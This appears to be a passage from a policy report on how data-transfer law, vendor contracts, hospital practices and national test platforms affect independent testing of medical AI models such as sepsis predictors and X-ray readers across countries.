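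Most of these projects studied the causes of disease or compared how often it occurs, and none tested an AI model. Such work often needs individual records from many countries in one place, because a single country may have only a handful of patients with a rare subtype. The academies say that researchers sometimes send their code to the data instead, but regard this as a temporary solution that does not allow highly specialised analyses. This limitation is less of a problem for someone testing a finished model.

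Stalling these projects may still have hindered testing, because a worldwide collection of cohorts is one of the few sources with enough cases to test a model that predicts a rare cancer. This harm is plausible but much harder to count than suspended studies.

People also disagree about the cause. The European Parliament's research service concluded in 2019 that the GDPR's likely effect on transfers out of Europe was neither positive nor negative, a conclusion the academies dispute. The NIH Office of Science Policy's *Crossing the Data Sharing Bridge, One Regulation at a Time* identifies both the regulation and individuals' reactions to it as causes. If a cautious lawyer stopped a project that the law allowed, a new agreement might not restart it.

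The European Commission's new standard clauses, issued in June 2021, did not solve the NIH's legal problem. The academies had already warned that the draft left the issues of lawsuits and compensation unresolved. GA4GH's *Navigating international data transfers under GDPR*, a brief from an alliance that sets standards for sharing genomic data, reports that US federal agencies have no transfer mechanism readily available. The figure of 40 cancer studies dates from about 2021, so it does not show how many have since resumed.

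### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

In 2023 the EU and the United States introduced the Data Privacy Framework, which American companies join by certifying that they will follow its privacy principles. European organisations can then send them personal data without standard contractual clauses, much as they could to a country with a general adequacy decision. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, can act against a company that breaks its promise. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026.

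Most American universities and hospitals cannot join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Members must be under the authority of the FTC or the Department of Transportation, and the FTC generally has no authority over non-profit organisations or government bodies. That excludes the NIH and most teaching hospitals, but not AI companies or for-profit hospital chains. Bloomberg Law's *How EU–US Data Privacy Plan Might Fare in CJEU Appeal* (2025) describes the framework as a system for US companies.

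Suppose the company in A is American and the hospital in B is European. If the company has joined the framework and the hospital has a lawful ground for using its patient records, the hospital can send them to the company's hosted model without standard clauses. This makes it easier for the hospital to test the model on its own patients. But the hospital would need the clauses to send the same records to a non-profit American university for an independent test.

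The framework may not last. The EU's Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, in cases started by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the current one. He argued that the American body that reviews Europeans' complaints is not independent, and that US intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025) and was still waiting for a ruling in mid-November 2026.

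The US Supreme Court has since given opponents another argument by upholding, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The framework relies on the FTC's independence. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, says the ruling has major implications for data transfers. Schrems is preparing a new challenge, and in July the board of European data protection authorities asked the Commission to review the framework.

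Officials from both sides told a conference in November that the agreement remains sound. The American official said the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. The European official said the Supreme Court's decision does not affect other routes, such as standard clauses.

Latombe's case could still affect those other routes. Much of it concerns what American intelligence agencies may do with Europeans' data, and a hospital that uses standard clauses has to assess the same risk. The Court of Justice required that assessment in 2020, when it struck down the previous framework but upheld the clauses. A similar ruling now would mean more legal work for a European hospital sharing records with an American university, even though the university was never eligible to join the framework. The ruling could also come partway through a test lasting several years.

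### Joining the European Health Data Space

Researchers outside the EU will have to wait years longer than those inside it to apply to the European Health Data Space in their own name. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues explain that Article 75(5), which lets other countries join the network, takes effect on 26 March 2035.

To join, a country must meet the regulation's requirements and offer equivalent safeguards. It must also give EU researchers access to its health data on equivalent terms, and the European Commission must formally confirm that it does (Article 91). The country would then connect its catalogue of health data to the European one and receive applications through the same network.

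If C joined, its university could apply for records from EU hospitals, and a university in Lisbon could apply for records from C. If A joined as well, European researchers could look for faults in the sepsis model using patient records from A before any European hospital bought it.

Many countries may find the requirements for recognition too demanding. American privacy law consists largely of separate rules for different industries, and Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues expect that recognition would require significant legal reform and long negotiations, which they consider unlikely in the near term. The US Chamber of Commerce has urged the EU to allow international exchange of health data, but it strongly opposes forcing private companies to share their own datasets. These two aims may conflict, because European hospitals and companies will have to supply data, and equivalent access could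 mean imposing a similar duty on American ones.

Even with recognition, a university in C could obtain records from one member state and face further obstacles in another, because Article 90 lets member states set their own conditions.

Until 2035, organisations outside the EU can work with an institution there or set up a subsidiary. A subsidiary can apply for data permits like any other EU applicant, but the GDPR's transfer rules still apply if it sends personal data to its parent. A large AI company may already have a European office that could apply. A university is unlikely to set one up for a single test, so it would probably need a partner.

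Working through a partner suits validation better than many other kinds of research because the university usually needs only the results. The university still has to find a European group with time to do the work, and someone has to pay the fees for preparing the data.

The timetable could also slip. Member states must first set up their access bodies and secure environments and make their record systems work together. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues point to Germany, which has repeatedly postponed its national electronic health record because of technical, privacy and security problems.

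### American health agreements with African governments

The United States has also sought health data in connection with aid. It dissolved USAID, its main aid agency, in 2025 and then began negotiating five-year health agreements with individual governments. The aid supports work on diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* counts 36 countries that had signed by 19 November 2026. Of these, 25 are African, according to the list in Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*.

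Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) compares the agreements with Ethiopia, Kenya, Liberia, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda. All except Mozambique's require the government to negotiate a further arrangement for sharing data. Most of the terms run five to ten years, but Rwanda's runs 25 years. All seven let American officials examine data at a random sample of clinics, laboratories or programmes, up to 5% of them in most countries, to check compliance with US law. A country that refuses could lose its aid, which ranges from $124 million over five years for Liberia to $1.8 billion for Nigeria.

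The official reasons for sharing data mostly concern the aid. Health Policy Watch's *Former DOGE Official Driving US Bilateral Health Agreements With African Countries* describes an American template under which governments would share data for 25 years so that the United States can track the programme's long-term performance and account to Congress for the money. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, notes that the sharing is also meant to replace separate reporting systems for each disease and to help watch for outbreaks.

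The American and Kenyan governments both played down the privacy risk of their health deal. The head of the American mission in Kenya said the United States would receive only aggregated data and was just putting existing policies on paper, according to Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals*. In allAfrica's *Govt Assures Public On Data Privacy in New USD1.6bn Health Deal*, Kenya's health minister, Aden Duale, calls health data "a national strategic asset" and promises that the country's data protection regulator must approve any exchange.

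Critics doubt that so much data is needed and that the safeguards are adequate. The template's 25-year term far exceeds the funding period, and the proposed access includes electronic medical records. Human Rights Watch found that Kenya's main agreement requires compliance with Kenyan law and the regulator's approval only for information shared for audits. Liberia and Mozambique have no comprehensive data protection law. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* warns that once data passes into private ownership, holding anyone to account for misuse becomes extremely difficult.

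Another objection is that the countries would get too little in return. Several agreements commit governments to sending the United States samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens. According to Human Rights Watch, a leaked template would allow the United States to pass these to up to ten American organisations that can develop diagnostics or treatments. The template would not guarantee the supplying country access to the resulting products.

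Zimbabwe gave this as a reason for rejecting the American terms, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ghana Rebuffs US Health Deal*. Arab News' *Ghana becomes the latest African country to reject a US health deal* (2026) reports that Ghana objected that the United States wanted access to far more data than such an agreement would typically need. Zambia asked for changes to a draft that also tied the aid to a separate agreement on minerals, but signed on 8 October 2026.

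In Kenya, civil society groups challenged the agreement in court. A judge suspended it while the case continued, and on 8 December 2026 the High Court annulled both the agreement and the related data-sharing agreement. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports that the court refused the government's request to suspend the ruling for 30 days.

KELIN, a Kenyan health and human rights organisation, reports in *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) that the court objected to how the government had concluded both agreements. The government had not met the constitution's requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability. On this account, the ruling does not ban sharing Kenyan health data with foreigners, and a new agreement might survive if the government consulted the public first.

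Neither Human Rights Watch nor JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) mentions a clause on testing AI. JURIST criticises the Kenyan data-sharing agreement for not addressing the risk that AI could identify people in aggregated data. The State Department has not posted the data-sharing texts, so another country's agreement could contain a testing clause, but the stated purposes make this unlikely.

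Kenya's agreement would have been little use to a tester even if it had survived. People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* reports that it covered data for running the joint health programme, and that Kenya undertook to release as little information about individuals as possible. Suppose the released totals showed that 300 of 20,000 people screened in one county had tuberculosis. The university in C could use that 1.5% rate to estimate how many of an X-ray reader's alerts would be correct there. It could not measure the reader's sensitivity, which requires the software's result and the diagnosis for each patient. The university would also have needed separate permission to use the data, because the agreement provided them to the US government.

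The African governments could themselves have asked for a clause requiring any diagnostic AI bought with the money to pass a test on local patients, which is close to what the MIDAS researchers recommend. But a country that relies on American aid for HIV treatment is in a weak position to add demands. Ghana and Zimbabwe protected their data by refusing the American terms, but this did not get any product tested.

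### Networks that leave the records in place

Research groups tested the stroke models and the intensive care score across borders under agreements with data holders, without a treaty on health data. In both cases the researchers chose the question and published poor results along with good ones, and each data holder decided whether to take part.

The American hospital group Mayo Clinic has a more commercial arrangement, Mayo Clinic Platform, which expanded its network in 2023 to hospitals in Brazil, Canada and Israel. Each hospital keeps control of its own de-identified records, and approved users work with the data without removing them. The platform has also offered developers a validation service that reports on a model's accuracy and possible bias.

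A service like this could show the company in A that its sepsis model works badly on Brazilian patients before it tries to sell the model there. But if the company can keep the report private, other hospitals may never hear about the problem. For the university in C to run an independent test, the network would have to admit it without the company's approval and let it publish the result. The university would also need a copy of the model.

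Networks of hospitals also include only the institutions that want to join and can do the work, a weakness that governments could correct. Most of the intensive care registries that the researchers approached never completed the study, and a hospital that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to stay out. Europe's access bodies will be able to demand records from hospitals that never agreed to take part in a test, and this power could matter more to testers than easier transfers abroad.

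## Obstacles to independent testing other than data law

Even if B repealed all its restrictions on health data, the university in C might still be unable to test the sepsis model. The company could refuse to supply the model, the hospitals could decline to take part, or a contract could keep the result confidential. Much of the evidence on these obstacles comes from the United States, where no export rule applies to testing an American model on American patients.

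### What vendors disclose

Testers cannot check a vendor's claims without knowing what they are. In a news story reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, the researchers who tested the Epic Sepsis Model complain of an "underbelly" of confidential performance documents that nobody has peer-reviewed. According to ContagionLive, they also said that it is hard to know how far to trust a vendor's confidential information sheet without an independent evaluation. The vendor decides matters such as which predictions to count, and these choices greatly changed the results in the sepsis studies.

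American hospitals briefly had a right to more information about the predictive tools in their record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025, certified record software with a predictive tool had to give its users 31 facts about the tool, including who funded it, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. A university without a licence for the software had no such right, and the rule did not require anyone independent to check the facts.

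The US government is now withdrawing the requirement. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, proposed removing it along with many other certification criteria, arguing in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* that such criteria duplicated other rules, covered well-established features or impeded innovation. The final rule removes 14 of the 60 criteria, down from the 34 ONC proposed, but still drops the AI requirement, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states that the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Large hospital groups can still demand the same information before signing a contract, but small hospitals have less bargaining power.

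A company must supply clinical evidence to get a CE mark, but Antonissen and colleagues point out that this evidence is not public. European regulators see it, while hospitals and outside testers usually have to rely on published papers.

### What a software contract allows

Contracts between vendors and hospitals are often confidential too, but Washington State has published one. *Statewide Contract No. 23023* (Washington State Department of Enterprise Services, 2024) sets the terms on which the state's agencies and public universities can buy Epic's software, and includes a standard agreement for each buyer to sign.

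The agreement gives a hospital strong reasons to test. Epic does not warrant that the software is accurate, and the hospital must satisfy itself that it is before staff use it on patients. If a patient sues over their care, the hospital must generally cover Epic's costs where the law allows. This does not apply if Epic's negligence over a software error was the only cause and the hospital had met all its duties, including the duty to test.

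But the agreement also limits who can help the hospital:

- The hospital may give access to the software only to its affiliates in the United States.
- An outside organisation that helps with the hospital's operations needs an agreement with Epic before it sees Epic's confidential information. Epic can decline, for example because of weak intellectual property protection in the outsider's country or bad experiences with the outsider in the past.
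- If someone with access is helping to develop software that overlaps with Epic's, the hospital must end the access or the development work, unless Epic agreed to it in advance.

The last restriction could exclude some of the best-qualified testers, because a university group that knows enough about sepsis prediction to judge Epic's model may well be building its own. These terms seem mainly intended to stop competitors from copying the software. A hospital might avoid them by giving the university only a file of scores and outcomes, if the scores do not count as Epic's confidential information.

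The agreement is less restrictive about publishing results. Neither side may disclose the other's confidential information without consent, but the 21st Century Cures Act, an American law of 2016, protects many communications about certified record software. Under the agreement, which recognises this protection, the hospital should reveal no more confidential information than necessary. A hospital could probably publish an AUC under these terms, and several of Epic's customers have published theirs. The protection applies to developers of certified record software, so it may not extend to a company that sells only an X-ray reader.

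Epic's terms are stricter for foreign testers. Acumen's *Epic Pass-Through Terms and Third Party Software and Data* (2025) sets out the conditions that Epic attaches when another company supplies its software to medical practices. They prohibit anyone from using the software outside the United States unless Epic agrees in writing. Without that agreement, a university in C could not log in to test a model, even if American law allowed it and every patient had consented. Because Epic imposes this restriction itself, it would remain even if governments repealed their own territorial restrictions.

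### How many products have published evidence

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is the newest American count and covers every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered clinical trials and 12 to peer-reviewed papers. Three devices had trials that measured outcomes important to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, a university sponsored one, and one was a partnership.

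Outsiders may have tested more than one or two American devices. The researchers found trials through links on the FDA's own pages and searched for papers that mentioned outcomes such as deaths and complications. These methods would probably miss a university study that tested a product on old X-rays and reported its AUC.

Estimates of how many radiology AI products have been tested depend heavily on the method. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials for 3 of 1,059 radiology devices on the American market, or 0.3%. Antonissen and colleagues looked for any peer-reviewed study that named a product, and found at least one for 66% of 173 radiology products with a CE mark, which allows sale in Europe. Much of this gap probably comes from the difference in method, because companies often sell the same products in both markets.

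In the European count, about 59 of the 173 products had no published study, so at most about 114 could have had a published independent one. The totals don't show how many did, because Antonissen and colleagues assessed independence by paper, not by product. Their literature search ended in March 2023. In a newer count, Antonissen and colleagues searched for papers published up to January 2025 on CE-marked programs for lung cancer screening. A similar share, 6 of 16, had no peer-reviewed evidence, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

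Published evidence also tends to arrive after hospitals have started buying. Of 85 products on the European market in both 2020 and 2023, 39% had at least one published paper in 2020 and 81% did in 2023. A hospital buying in 2020 would have found no papers on most of these products.

Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives for the shortage of trials. Most AI devices reach the American market after the company shows that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which may itself have had little testing. Investors reward a company for getting FDA clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device even if no one has shown that it helps patients. A company that pays for a demanding trial therefore risks a bad result and gains little from a good one. The researchers add that other countries often treat FDA clearance as sufficient, so a hospital abroad may buy a product because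 of an FDA decision that required no test on patients like its own.

### Which hospitals test their models

Hospitals can test a model on their own patients without sending data anywhere, so the share that do gives some idea of how much testing happens when export rules do not restrict it. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 2,425 American acute-care hospitals to a 2023 survey. According to McDill's *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (2025), 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked them for bias, meaning errors that affect some groups of patients more than others.

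Probably fewer than 39% of these hospitals had tested none of their models. In the survey, hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated, from "all" to "none". ONC analyzed the same survey and found that 63% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and another 17% had checked some or a few. Nong's figure is close to 63%, so it probably leaves out hospitals that had tested only some of their models.

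Testing became more thorough in 2024, when 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% had done so for bias. About 3% said they had checked none for accuracy, and 15% did not know, even though the person answering was usually the hospital's chief information officer.

The averages conceal large differences between types of hospital.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Checked all or most models for accuracy | For bias |
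|---|---|---|
| Members of a hospital group | 76% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 52% | 45% |

The share of group hospitals testing their predictive models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in a year, while the share of independent hospitals doing so fell from 44% to 41%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues also found more testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had built some of their own models. They suggest that building a model and testing one take similar skills. A hospital that buys all its models from its record vendor, as 24% did, may have nobody with those skills.

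Contracts with Epic, the leading record vendor, contain the restrictions described above, yet its customers test models more than other hospitals do. This suggests that the terms do not prevent hospitals from testing models themselves, and the duty to test in Epic's agreement may even encourage them to do so. The restrictions could still hinder testing, however, because Epic's customers may test more only because they are larger and richer.

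Only 58% of hospitals responded to the survey in 2023 and 51% in 2024, although ONC weighted the answers to allow for this. Hospitals reported their own behaviour, so one that had only glanced at a vendor's dashboard could have said that it had evaluated the model. The survey also had no question about whether hospitals published their results, and a hospital in B cannot use results that were not published.

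The work of testing is also growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that hospitals with AI used it for about nine of the 16 purposes listed in the 2025 survey. More than half of all hospitals used it to help read medical images, and most of those hospitals got all their image-reading tools from sources other than their health record vendor. A hospital that wants an outsider to test all its models may therefore have to negotiate with several companies.

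### Refusals within one country

A researcher requesting records from a hospital in the same city can face many of the same delays as a researcher abroad. Each hospital may require its own ethics review, its own contract and a fee for preparing the data. Under the European Health Data Space, officials will be able to meet every deadline and still take eight months to provide Portuguese records to a Portuguese researcher.

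These delays are more likely when a test needs several hospitals. Suppose a university invites ten hospitals in its own country, and each has an 80% chance of finishing the paperwork and supplying usable records within a year. If those chances are independent, the university can expect eight to finish on time, but the chance that all ten will is only about 11%.

Hospitals that already exchange records may not be able to use that connection for testing. Epic's customers share patients' files through a network called Care Everywhere. Its rules, included in Acumen's document, let a hospital request records only to treat the patient, and they specifically exclude research. Data transfer law has a small part in these rules. A hospital may decline a request from another country if it reasonably believes the transfer would be illegal, but it must explain its reasons if asked.

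A hospital may also refuse a test because it has sold exclusive rights to the records, fears embarrassment or has nobody to do the work. Privacy is a convenient reason to give because few people will argue with it. Researchers may therefore hear that data law prevented a test the hospital would have refused anyway. They may also overlook the role of data law if a hospital's lawyers privately object to a transfer while its managers say they are too busy.

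### Who can publish bad news

The Michigan researchers needed only their own hospital's permission to publish their results, not Epic's cooperation. If the hospital's managers had vetoed the paper, researchers at another Epic customer could have done the same study.

This protection disappears when one organisation controls every hospital. If B's health ministry bought the sepsis model for every hospital and employed the testers, its veto would stop anyone in B from publishing, and a foreign university would need its permission to get the records. An exemption from export rules may therefore help testers more in a country with one powerful health ministry than in a country with hundreds of independent hospitals.

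Public records laws can help. State hospitals in Washington are subject to one, and their agreement with Epic says so. If a journalist asked such a hospital for a document that Epic considered confidential, Epic could go to court or ask the hospital to withhold it, but Epic would not make the final decision.

Registering tests in advance is another safeguard, because it lets outsiders see when results are missing. Of the 34 devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to registered trials, only 12 had posted results. Some of the other trials may still have been running, but anyone can look them up and ask. Nobody can look up an unregistered test that a vendor or ministry has kept secret. If B's ministry had to register each test and name the participating hospitals before the test began, it could still withhold a bad result, but outsiders would see that a result was missing.

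### National test platforms

A government can reduce its hospitals' dependence on vendors by testing products itself. In early 2026, India's health minister launched a national platform for this, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI (BODH). The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur developed it with the National Health Authority, the agency that runs India's public health insurance scheme and digital health network. BODH is meant to test AI tools before hospitals use them widely, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

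The records stay with the institutions that contribute them. India Medtoday (2026) reports that developers submit their algorithms to BODH, which assesses them for accuracy, robustness and bias without giving the developers access to patients' data. This would let a foreign company test its product on Indian patients' records without the records leaving India. But BODH is still at an early stage. In May, Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) described it as under development.

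The descriptions of BODH mention developers submitting their own models. If nobody else can submit one, the university in C could not use BODH to test the sepsis model without the company's help, and a company with a weak product could choose not to submit it. The government could prevent this by refusing to buy untested products.

Another concern is that BODH offers training as well as testing. Developers can train models at the sites that hold the data and take away the improved weights, as the institute's director explains in Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit*. This could produce better models for Indian patients, but BODH would need to reserve some patients, and preferably whole hospitals, only for testing.

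Repeated attempts can inflate a score even on reserved patients. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true AUC of 0.80 and measured with a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best version will score about 0.84 on average, although it is no better than the others. The gain would be smaller if BODH used the same patients each time, because the errors would then be similar. Ang reports in *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* that, under the plan for BODH, the institute would build safeguards against statistical dredging, the practice of searching through many results for one that looks good.

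The same plan promised performance benchmarks that the public could verify. It is unclear whether these will include results for products that fail. If companies can withdraw bad results, buyers will see only the successes and will not know how many products failed or how often the successful ones were resubmitted. The South African tuberculosis test handled this better by naming all 12 products and publishing the worst scores alongside the best.

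The National Health Authority may also end up helping to test products that it wants to use. Rediff reports that one aim of BODH is to improve the use of AI in handling claims under the public insurance scheme. The institute's involvement gives the testing some independence, but the testing would be more independent if the institute's researchers could publish results without the authority's approval.

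China's main state laboratory for drugs and medical devices, the National Institutes for Food and Drug Control, has built test sets for AI software, including one of retinal photographs and one of lung scans. The sets are closed, so companies cannot train on them. The laboratory's tests have more force than an academic paper because it belongs to the national regulator, which can refuse to approve a product that does badly. But if the regulator does not publish a failure, the result protects only Chinese patients, and a hospital in another country could still buy the product.

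### Would looser data rules lead to more tests?

Data law may still matter a lot even though there are other obstacles. Suppose a test goes ahead only if the company supplies the model, a hospital supplies the records, someone has the money and skill to run it, the tester is free to publish, and the law permits it. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, about 3 of every 100 worthwhile tests will take place. Repealing the legal restrictions would double that to about 6. Keeping them but removing the other four obstacles would raise it to 50.

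These numbers are invented, but they show how both sides could be right. Clinical researchers could say that data law halves the number of tests, and their critics could say that repealing it would leave 94 of the 100 undone. Real conditions also affect one another. For example, a company that wants a test will pay lawyers to find a legal route, and a hospital that does not want one may never ask whether the law allows it.

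To measure privacy law's effect on testing properly, researchers would need to compare the number of tests before and after a change in the law, and over the same period in places where the law did not change. The reviews that attribute the shortage of tests to privacy law do not attempt this. The European academies counted joint research projects, not tests of models.

Antonissen and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between two sets of papers on radiology software. The first set ran from 2015 to May 2020, with the GDPR taking effect midway through, and the second ran to March 2023. Between the two, the share of studies with data from several centres rose from 30% to 41%, but the share with data from several countries fell from 15% to 11%.

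This pattern is weak evidence that European law made it harder to combine records across borders while hospitals in the same country were learning to work together. The 95% confidence interval for the change in multinational studies runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 1, so chance could explain the change. The pandemic disrupted research during the second period, and many of the products were different. The second set may also include older papers about products that were new to the list.

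In the second set, 249 of the 421 studies (59%) did not report using data from more than one centre. A ban on exporting data would not have stopped those researchers from adding a second hospital in their own country. Privacy law might have stopped them, because the GDPR also regulates sharing within a country, but so might cost, paperwork or a lack of interest.

The United States long had looser rules on exporting health data than Europe, but 23 of the 34 device trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found took place only in the United States. This suggests that freedom to export records does not by itself produce international tests. The American rules may still have had an effect, since even more of the trials might have been domestic under stricter ones. The 10 international trials among those 34 are not comparable with the 11% of European radiology papers that used multinational data,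 because that percentage covers studies of every kind, not just registered trials.

Surveys could show which obstacles researchers meet most often. A good survey would cover abandoned tests as well as finished ones, and would collect refusal letters, because memories and second-hand explanations are unreliable. It would still miss researchers who never proposed a test because they assumed they would be refused.

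The American restrictions of April 2025 offer a better opportunity to measure the effect of data law, because they apply to six countries and not to most others. Suppose researchers in those six countries published 40 tests on American records in the three years before the rule and 24 in the three years after, while researchers elsewhere published 100 and then 90. If output in the six countries would also have fallen by 10% without the rule, researchers there would have published 36 tests. The rule would then have prevented about 12 tests, a third of the expected number. But worsening relations with China could also have reduced cooperation over the same period, and the estimate would then wrongly include tests lost for that reason.

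Researchers in Europe will have more direct evidence from 2029, when they will be able to use the access bodies' published refusals to count how many applications to test an algorithm failed on legal grounds. Those records will not include refusals by vendors.
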